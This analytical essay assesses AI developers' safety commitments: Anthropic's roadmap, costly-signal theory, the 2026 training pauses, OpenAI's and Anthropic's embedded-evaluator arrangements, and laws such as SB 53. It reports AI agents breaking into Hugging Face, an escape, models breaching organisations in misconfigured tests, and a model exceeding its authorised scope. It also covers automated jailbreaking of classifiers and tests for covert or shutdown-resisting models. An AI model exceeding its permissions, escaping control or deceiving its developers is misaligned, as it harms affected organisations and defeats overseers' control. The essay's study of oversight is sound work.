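| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open | New in October |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open | Added data centre and platform security as it builds more of its own facilities |

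Anthropic met five of the seven goals it has closed, on a fairly generous reading, and missed part of the other two. The labels "met" and "missed" don't show how much the work varied, since some goals needed a few people to write a document and others needed new research.

Red-teaming produced the best result in the record. Anthropic had put eight questions to bounty hunters between April and September. It gave the same eight to its automated system, which attacked three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days to do work that had taken the bounty programme weeks or months.

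The 24 comparisons reuse eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate ones would be. The goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, but Anthropic reports a comparison only for biological ones. Beating the best human entry is also different from beating all the participants together, since twenty mediocre jailbreaks may reveal more weaknesses than one excellent one. Anthropic judged its findings better in aggregate too, and plans to publish a longer account, which should help outsiders decide whether they agree.

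Anthropic's mock secure research environment was meant to show what its work would look like under extreme security. Researchers would do a small-scale version of their normal jobs on isolated networks, with few remote connections and strict physical controls, and Anthropic would find out how much this slowed them down. The first phase was an inventory of the required components and a rough estimate of costs and timing.

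On 5 May, Anthropic postponed its research goal on isolated networks by four and a half months, ten days before it was due. It had decided to put the staff and money into its broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Both reasons are plausible, and it would have been odd to keep people on a less useful project just to meet a published date.

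In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and gone further than the first phase required, building prototype environments and running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. But it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". On a strict reading, Anthropic arguably met its deadline, because the first phase required only the inventory and estimates, and the physical controls belonged to the wider project. But the results probably understate the burden of extreme security, which would also need physical controls, because someone who can walk up to a machine may not need to break into its network. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that the work partly changed the company's view of isolated networks.

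The provable inference project addressed a different danger, that an intruder might secretly alter a model after Anthropic had trained it. Each output was meant to carry a signature tying it to a particular set of model weights, the numbers that training produces, so that any change to the weights would be detectable. Anthropic built a prototype that checks this on the system that serves its customers. It also began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless glitch.

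Anthropic now calls this "inference verification", because it wants high assurance that outputs are genuine and there are several ways to get it. That is sensible engineering, but high assurance is a lower standard than proof, and an outsider can't tell from the announcement how hard the prototype would be to fool.

Anthropic's alignment goal was to check more systematically that training matched Claude's Constitution, a document it publishes describing the character and principles it wants the model to have. Anthropic did better on some parts of the goal than on others.

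Anthropic kept its public Constitution up to date, and it measures and reports how well each model it assesses follows it. It also wanted to use interpretability to learn things that behavioural tests miss, and says such evidence appears in all its recent system cards. It had promised to look for flaws in its own arguments that its models are aligned, mainly by building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether its tests caught them. It did some of this and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

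For these assessments of its models, the results were roughly the reverse of what Anthropic had predicted. In February it had moderate confidence in the parts that relied on interpretability and high confidence in the rest, although it acknowledged having done only limited exercises of the kind it was promising so far. The interpretability work apparently went well, but those exercises, which depend more on staff time than on scientific luck, fell short.

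Anthropic had only moderate confidence in another part of the goal, which was to examine a representative sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic tried this, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing it routinely. A later run also found nothing. These results don't establish that the check was useless, because the goal was to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and the process could have missed whatever Claude misses. Anthropic could have tested this by planting bad examples in the data and counting how many the process caught, but it doesn't report doing so.

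Anthropic had already changed this goal once. The February version gave it 90 days to update the public Constitution after changing the internal one. In July it started the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. Few readers would have noticed the difference without the archive. Suppose Anthropic revised the Constitution on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 September. The public would have seen the revision by 30 May under the old wording and by 30 November under the new one. The new rule helps because the public text describes models people are using, but it also lets Anthropic train a model for months on principles that nobody outside the company can read.

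Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due. It says that it needs time to work out which goals would help most with alignment and that it will publish more about its thinking, but it gives no date. The promise about updating the Constitution remains in place as a minimum.

Anthropic's July policy goal was to publish ambitious proposals for managing AI risks around the world. Anthropic said in a log entry of 8 July, a week after the deadline, that its Advanced AI Framework had met the goal. The framework was published before the deadline, since *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) covered it on 10 June. The goal included no test of ambition, so whether the proposals were ambitious is a matter of opinion.

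Anthropic promised more in its summary of the data retention goal than in the details. Some customers pay for a service in which Anthropic keeps no record of their conversations, which protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to detect. In the summary, Anthropic said it would analyse this problem and set new roadmap goals based on the result. In the details, it said it would either set a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. Anthropic finished the analysis on time and set no goal, which complied with the details but not the summary. It explained that it was already working on a major data retention project for some future models and didn't need a public deadline to keep it moving. This seems at odds with Anthropic's view that public goals help departments cooperate, though a company may not need that help for every project.

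The new goal on the pace of AI development has a similar option. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. This is a good way to commit to work whose outcome is uncertain, as long as readers remember that an explanation would also meet the goal.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already written about both subjects on which Anthropic owes a policy paper. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he outlined laws that would require embedded evaluators and slow the development of the most advanced models. He called this an early outline, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) summarises it as five broad elements. Anthropic may want to count the essay toward its goals, as it counted the Advanced AI Framework. For the December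 goal, that would be fair only if the essay had also settled how governments should support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Objections to the roadmap

Anthropic assesses its own roadmap results. It decides what "broadly achieved" means, and it cites no outside check on any result in its log. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the nonprofit METR has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports and now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could easily ask an outside reviewer to check its roadmap results too.

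Anthropic grades its own goals, and it has given at least one a flattering label. The archive lists the moonshot goal as "Completed September 30, 2026" and mentions the missing physical controls only further down the page. But Anthropic did disclose that gap. It also volunteered that it had done less testing with misaligned models than it intended, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. A company that wanted only to look good would have left out both admissions, so they make the rest of the log somewhat more believable, though readers can't tell what else Anthropic might have omitted.

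Anthropic also redacts some of the roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The security redactions are hard to argue with, since a list of planned improvements reveals present weaknesses. But they make it difficult to check the largest open goal, which is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. If the list had 40 items, Anthropic might count 25 as a strong majority, or it might require 35. Outsiders who can't read the whole list also can't tell whether it completed the hard ones.

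Full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so many people could recognize a false claim of success. That probably deters outright lies more than it deters slight exaggeration. Without helping attackers, Anthropic could also publish the number of items, the number it must finish and, each quarter, the number it has finished.

The roadmap is also not binding. Its items are public goals, and Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that they are not hard commitments, so it can postpone or retire one without breaking a promise. The closest Anthropic comes to a promise about changes is saying it will try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute".

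So far Anthropic has never said that it changed a goal because it was unable to meet it. It says it postponed the research environment, left out the physical controls and retired the alignment goal because it preferred to do other work or to think more. These explanations may all be accurate, but a company with too few security engineers to finish two projects would also choose one and describe the choice as a matter of priorities. Anthropic could make it easier to tell a change of priorities from a failure by reporting roughly how many people it had planned to assign to a goal and how many it did assign.

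Binding commitments would also have drawbacks. If Anthropic had promised to finish the research environment by 15 May whatever happened, it might have delayed more valuable security work or rushed out a poor report. It might also have chosen only goals it was certain to meet. It had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal, and a cautious lawyer would have advised against promising it.

Anthropic chooses which goals to set, keep and retire, so easier goals may remain while harder ones disappear. Its success rate could then rise even if its work got no better. Two of the five open goals are to publish documents. The only alignment goal is gone, and Anthropic has not replaced it.

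The rest of the record fits this pattern less well. Anthropic finished a difficult research goal early and expanded its security goal in October. Two of its targets for January are also demanding: an automated system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and a central record of all critical AI development that other AI systems search for signs of sabotage. After less than ten months and seven closed goals, it is too early to say that Anthropic is keeping only the easy ones.

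Alignment is the exception, and the uncertainty of research only partly excuses this. Most of the goal Anthropic retired was work it could decide to do, such as building misaligned models and testing its methods on them. It could have kept that part, specifying a number of models and a new date, while it reconsidered the rest.

Anthropic's roadmap no longer has a dated goal for consistent alignment audits, although it still lists them among the things the company expects to have accomplished by early 2027. This gap is more serious because Anthropic thinks it plausible that, as soon as then, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include AI.

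## What makes a commitment believable

Anthropic could retire its alignment goal in October with little visible harm to itself, because it had never promised to meet the goal. A promise is easier to believe when the developer would lose a lot by breaking it, because a developer that didn't plan to keep it would have a good reason not to make it. Economists and political scientists developed this idea long before AI companies made safety commitments, mainly by studying job applicants and military threats.

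### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be good. Suppose a good worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 1. A year of study costs a good worker 0.5, in money and effort, and costs everyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to people who have studied for a year and a half and 1 to the rest, studying that long raises anyone's pay by 1. That much study costs good workers 0.75, so they do it, but it would cost the others 1.5, so they don't. Employers can then rely on the diploma to identify good workers, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

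A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate. The total burden matters less than how much heavier it is for an insincere party than for a sincere one. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project may fund excellent research, but a company of the same size that cared nothing about alignment could have afforded it just as easily, so the grant is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

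The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government that wants others to believe a threat can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands, by making the threat so publicly that its own voters would punish it for backing down. It loses nothing by tying its hands if it follows through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but the risk of war is higher because they can't easily retreat. A developer can trap itself similarly if it stakes its reputation on a plan that turns out to be a mistake.

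Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. A company ties its hands when it publicly commits to test its models, because it faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. It sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover, such as by investing heavily in testing facilities.

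Installment costs come later, and the company has to keep bearing them. CSET's examples include continuous verification of AI systems, and Anthropic's duty to keep publishing Risk Reports is similar. Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover some of them depending on what it does afterwards, as with investment in interpretable models.

Reducible costs, which a company can later offset, are often weak evidence of sincerity. Interpretability research can make a company's models easier to repair and sell, so the company might fund it even if it had no interest in safety. OpenAI's subsidies for cyberdefence have the same weakness because they may win it customers.

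Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, which probably meant giving up early customers. Imbrie and colleagues called this a costly signal of restraint. One of those colleagues, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. But outsiders couldn't tell how many customers Anthropic had given up, or whether Claude had been ready to sell.

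### When a promise is worth faking

Suppose a developer wants credit for a safety project but does not intend to carry it out. Announcing the project would bring it a benefit *b*, such as good press and easier recruitment. Outsiders would catch the deception with probability *p*, and the developer would then lose *L* through resignations, lost customers and stricter regulation. Its expected loss is *p* × *L*, so it makes the announcement if *b* is greater than *p* × *L*.

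Suppose a developer gains a benefit *b* of 10 from making a pledge it doesn't intend to keep, and suffers a loss *L* of 40 if outsiders show that it broke the pledge. If the pledge is vague, the chance *p* that they can show this might be only 10%. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the developer comes out 6 ahead by faking the pledge. If the pledge has a date and a test, *p* might rise to 60%. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 40 = 24, so faking the pledge would leave the developer 14 worse off. The developer breaks even when *p* is 10/40, or 25%.

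Readers should therefore react differently to the two pledges. Suppose they think half of all developers are sincere. Any developer can safely make the vague pledge, so hearing it should leave their estimate at 50%. Only sincere developers have a reason to make the testable one, but some insincere developers may make it anyway because they overrate their ability to hide things. If one in five insincere developers does, then out of 100 developers, 50 sincere and 10 insincere ones will make the testable pledge. A developer that makes it therefore has a 50/60, or about 83%, chance of being sincere.

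Governments can also discourage faking by raising *L*, for instance with fines. But at a 10% chance of detection, *L* would have to exceed 100 before the vague pledge stopped being worth faking. No fine would be large enough if nobody could ever show a breach.

The analysis so far leaves out honest developers who fail. Suppose an honest developer wants to announce a research goal that it has a 50% chance of reaching. If outsiders are 60% likely to notice a failure, and punish it as they would a lie, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12. This exceeds the benefit of 10, so the developer also keeps quiet or chooses an easier goal. If outsiders were half as harsh towards developers that tried and explained what went wrong, the expected loss would fall to 6, and the goal would be worth announcing. This is a reason to be fairly lenient with Anthropic, which admitted that it did less testing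 with misaligned models than it intended.

A company also consists of many people, whose intentions differ and change. Leike and Sutskever probably meant what they wrote about Superalignment, but other people controlled the compute, and after the two men left, the pledge became a problem for the managers who stayed. A company benefits from an announcement immediately, but the losses may come years later, when somebody else may be in charge.

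Finally, a developer may sincerely believe in a safeguard and spend a lot of money on it, and the safeguard may still not work.

### The training pauses of 2026

A developer that has stopped training has already paid for the pause, so nobody needs to guess whether it will follow through. It is harder to tell whether a purely selfish company would have done the same. Suppose a pause costs a company 5, and another serious incident would cost it 40. Just after an incident, the chance of another might be 30%, and repairs during the pause might reduce it to 10%. The pause then saves the company 8 on average (20% of 40), which is more than the pause costs, so the company should stop training even if it cares only about profit. If there had been no incident, and the pause reduced the chance from 5% to 3%, it would save only 0.8. A company that paused then would probably care somewhat about other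 people's safety.

The main training pauses of 2026 followed incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its 11-day halt came after the escape of 20 September. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

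Both companies therefore had strong selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, frightened business customers and strengthened the case for regulation. The pauses show that the two companies would give up some research time after an embarrassing failure, when a more reckless company might have carried on. But the pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

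How long a company pauses could be more informative, because a selfish company would restart as soon as further delay cost more than it saved. But outsiders can't tell when the repairs reached that point. OpenAI also announced its two-week pause only after it ended, so the announcement didn't commit it to anything, and it could have restarted after four days without telling the public.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could have released it with a warning in the system card, and customers might have put up with the fault.

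OpenAI may also have had selfish reasons for this decision. After the events of the summer, a model known to exceed its permissions could have exposed it to expensive claims, and few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. The cost was probably also smaller than it looked in September, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If most customers waited, OpenAI lost several weeks of additional sales, which is much less than the value of a whole model, so much of the cost was what CSET calls reducible.

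A pause would be more convincing if, before anything went wrong, the company had published the condition that would trigger it, and if someone outside the company could confirm from the computing logs that training had stopped. In both summer pauses, the public mostly had to take the companies' word for what they stopped and for how long.

### OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic

Outside checks make a developer's other promises more believable because they raise the chance of catching a breach. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, meaning outside researchers who work inside a developer, have access to its models, data and staff, and report independently. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like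 access" to internal systems.

As worded, the pledge scores only two on the specificity count, for who and what. But "employee-like" turned out to be fairly easy to apply as a test, since most people know roughly what an employee can do. An employee can message colleagues, ask a stranger in another department for help and overhear that a project is going badly.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months. They will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will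 spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Goodfire, the fourth, will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may be very useful for making models safer, but of the four it is the least like an independent check.

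The table compares the pilots with what Altman's phrase suggests, and with the terms that Anthropic gave METR in October.

| | What "employee-like" suggests | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's terms for METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Open-ended | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | No end date reported |
| Scope | Wide access to internal systems | Agreed topics, such as one training run for METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
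| Staff to interview | Any colleague | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR |
| Internal messages | Slack, or whatever colleagues use | No Slack | Tools roughly like those of the risk teams, with messages not specified |
| Publication | No right to publish | Two Apollo reports, which OpenAI can redact; nothing public from Transluce on internal-only models | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |

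As the last row shows, an outside check requires more than an employee's access. Employees usually can't publish what they find, and a company can fire them for sharing it. An evaluator needs the same access but also the freedom to share findings, and a pledge could easily provide only one of these.

The limits on Apollo matter most in combination. Suppose an engineer knows that managers ignored an alarm about a model, but OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer to speak to Apollo. If the engineer approaches Apollo anyway, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the engineer. If an approved colleague tells Apollo the same story, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can't read Slack, which would be an obvious place to look for confirmation.

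OpenAI can refuse to confirm the story, but Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This offers real protection because a pattern of refusals would look bad. But readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and they might misjudge how serious it was.

*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will find that promise hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence about a model may well also contain trade secrets.

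### Critics and assessors

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought talking to staff was important because it reveals what an evaluator has failed to ask about. Evaluators who read only the documents they requested will have trouble finding a problem they don't suspect.

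Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further and called the announcement a retreat from Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access.

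The three fired employees had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and knew how such arrangements operate, though people who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral. OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, employees who know about them may hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward.

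Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The article also says the Hugging Face investigators had only two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's four months is a big improvement by comparison.

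As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone judging what the company's promises are worth. METR may discover that a training run produced a deceptive model, but it won't check whether managers followed the Preparedness Framework.

In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

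Ahmad's argument is a good one for claims about models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives its users learns more from testing it at several stages of training than from reading the staff's messages. John Steidley of Palisade Research gave an example, reported in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down only because its developer trained it for that test, and an evaluator needs the training data to find out. Companies mostly used to bring in outsiders shortly before release, so access to unfinished models is a substantial advance.

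The lack of an industry standard is a weaker defence, because OpenAI could have done what Altman had said without one. Altman chose the comparison with employees himself, and it was clear without a standard that Slack was missing. METR had also published proposals on 14 October that included private interviews with staff, and Anthropic had announced its own arrangement the next day. A common standard would still have made it easier to compare OpenAI's pilots with other companies' programmes.

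OpenAI may have good security reasons to start small, since every additional person with access to unreleased models is another possible leak. Its promise to deepen access is too vague to test, but some next steps are more specific. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and more information about how test results affect releases. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader METR assessment of its monitors, although the two organizations haven't settled the scope.

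The assessors don't claim to have employee-level access. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, and said a truly independent assessment would need an employee's access to relevant data and records, even when a developer wanted to hide them. Apollo considered permission to describe the pilot's limits publicly an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. METR had asked for a broad survey of misalignment, including internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

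Altman seems to have set no deadline, so OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge by widening the pilots, but it had not done so as of November. Outsiders could detect the shortfall within a day, so evidently either the loss from being caught didn't deter OpenAI or its leaders hadn't worked out what the pledge would require. The second explanation is plausible because Altman made the promise on the same day as Amodei's essay.

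OpenAI was also under pressure to announce something. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that at about the same time, California sued the company over the Hugging Face breach and dozens of other alleged losses of control. OpenAI linked the pilots to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, not to Altman's pledge. A company under this much pressure might hire assessors whatever it thought of them, so the programme's terms are better evidence of the company's attitude than the decision to have a programme.

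### Anthropic's delivery

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after its pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish findings about risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

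These terms come much closer to the pledge than OpenAI's do, but they cover only METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. For now, a critic could fairly describe the programme as one embedded evaluator and several ordinary contractors.

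Anthropic's terms with METR also came out of negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Public attention may have helped. METR presumably also had some bargaining power, since Amodei had named it in his essay as a suitable evaluator and would have been embarrassed if it had withdrawn.

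METR still has no access to model architecture, which could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic can reasonably treat its designs as its most valuable secret, but METR may then have to accept the company's description of the new design.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and an inspection process refined over decades (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to leave some areas unexamined. Krell sells security services and offered no evidence about METR's workload, but the Hugging Face investigators had this same difficulty.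 METR also lacks the legal powers of bank inspectors, since it is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's first big publications after the announcement came out on 5 November, and they are a partial test of how Anthropic treats an evaluator with bad news. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

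METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal performance data, employee surveys, and computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

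METR published some unwelcome conclusions, including that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August had, on the whole, understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only Anthropic's public report could hardly have reached that conclusion, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

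However, the terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

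His argument is plausible, but also convenient for a company with something to hide. The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate depends heavily on how it analyses the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.1 times, Anthropic's progress has barely sped up, while at 2.9 times the company does almost three years' work in one. Readers who doubt METR's central estimate can't examine the redacted evidence to choose a better one.

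Anthropic published the reports shortly before its planned stock market listing, but that may be a weaker sign of honesty than it seems, because investors could easily have read "twice as fast" as good news about the product, whatever it meant for safety. Anthropic probably took a greater risk by allowing the finding about the early-warning threshold to be published.

The new arrangement should permit fewer redactions. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as the categories that Anthropic can remove, and an explanation of what is speeding up its research doesn't obviously belong in any of them. If METR studies the same question again under the October terms, it should be able to publish much more of its evidence, and it can object publicly if Anthropic removes as much as before.

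For now, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but it uses computing credits that developers give it and needs their permission to do further assessments.

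## When a published commitment becomes legally enforceable

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, so it has little recourse if Anthropic stops cooperating. A state attorney general can issue a subpoena and take a company to court. But breaking a promise to the public isn't usually illegal in itself, so most safety commitments never lead to a subpoena or a lawsuit.

A developer's statement can gain legal force in three ways. A law can require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A law can ban false or misleading statements about AI safety. And general consumer and securities laws apply to what any company tells its customers and investors.

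### Laws that require a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), major AI companies must publish and follow frameworks for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The companies also may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

The company still writes its own framework. The framework has to cover certain subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards and security, but California doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any important change and its reasons within 30 days.

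By 10 February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking skills. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but a year earlier the same accusation could have embarrassed OpenAI without exposing it to any penalty.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Signing the accompanying Code of Practice, which includes a safety framework, is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's duties, while one that refuses must show this another way.

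New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, resembles California's law.

| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports, misleading statements | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
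| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports, false statements | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 72 minutes in 2025, so California's fine alone would do little to deter it. A court's finding that it had broken a safety law might deter it more. The European fine is much larger, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue.

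An Illinois law will require audits from 2028. Audits could make the other duties easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can't act on a breach that nobody discovers. Their value will depend largely on whether auditors assess the quality of a company's safety reviews or only confirm that the reviews took place.

The California, New York and EU laws mostly concern safeguards and disclosures. They don't require a developer to spend a minimum amount on alignment research or solve any research problem. A research promise could become enforceable if a company included it in the framework it has to follow, so companies have a reason to publish such promises elsewhere.

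In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork. But an agreement with a federal agency might cover only testing, and Californians might then have had no published framework to compare with the company's behaviour.

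### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code. OpenAI kept it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which it said includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. So California's duty to follow a published framework presumably applies to the new document and not directly to the older one.

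OpenAI treats extremely capable hacking models differently in the two documents. It calls such a model Critical in one and Tier 3 in the other, though it defines both levels in nearly the same words.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Can attack unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | The same phrase |
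| Before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | If the risk is too high, added safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it |
| During development | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for this level | If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development" |

OpenAI left its strictest rule out of the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. A reader could infer from it that OpenAI may not further develop a model whose risk is unacceptable, but the document doesn't state this. When OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra in August 2026, critics could reasonably ask whether it was breaking its Preparedness Framework, but they would have had a much weaker case under the Frontier Governance Framework.

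California could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public if it ignored the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI wrote that this framework and the newer document "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI might reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53.

The newer framework also has a narrower scope. It covers OpenAI's released models, and internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so OpenAI and a prosecutor could disagree about how much of the framework applied to them.

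The document contains a small research promise that OpenAI "will continue to research and develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks". The promise scores two on the specificity count because it specifies who will do the work and what the work is. SB 53 arguably makes it binding, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach unless OpenAI stopped the work completely.

### Consumer and securities law

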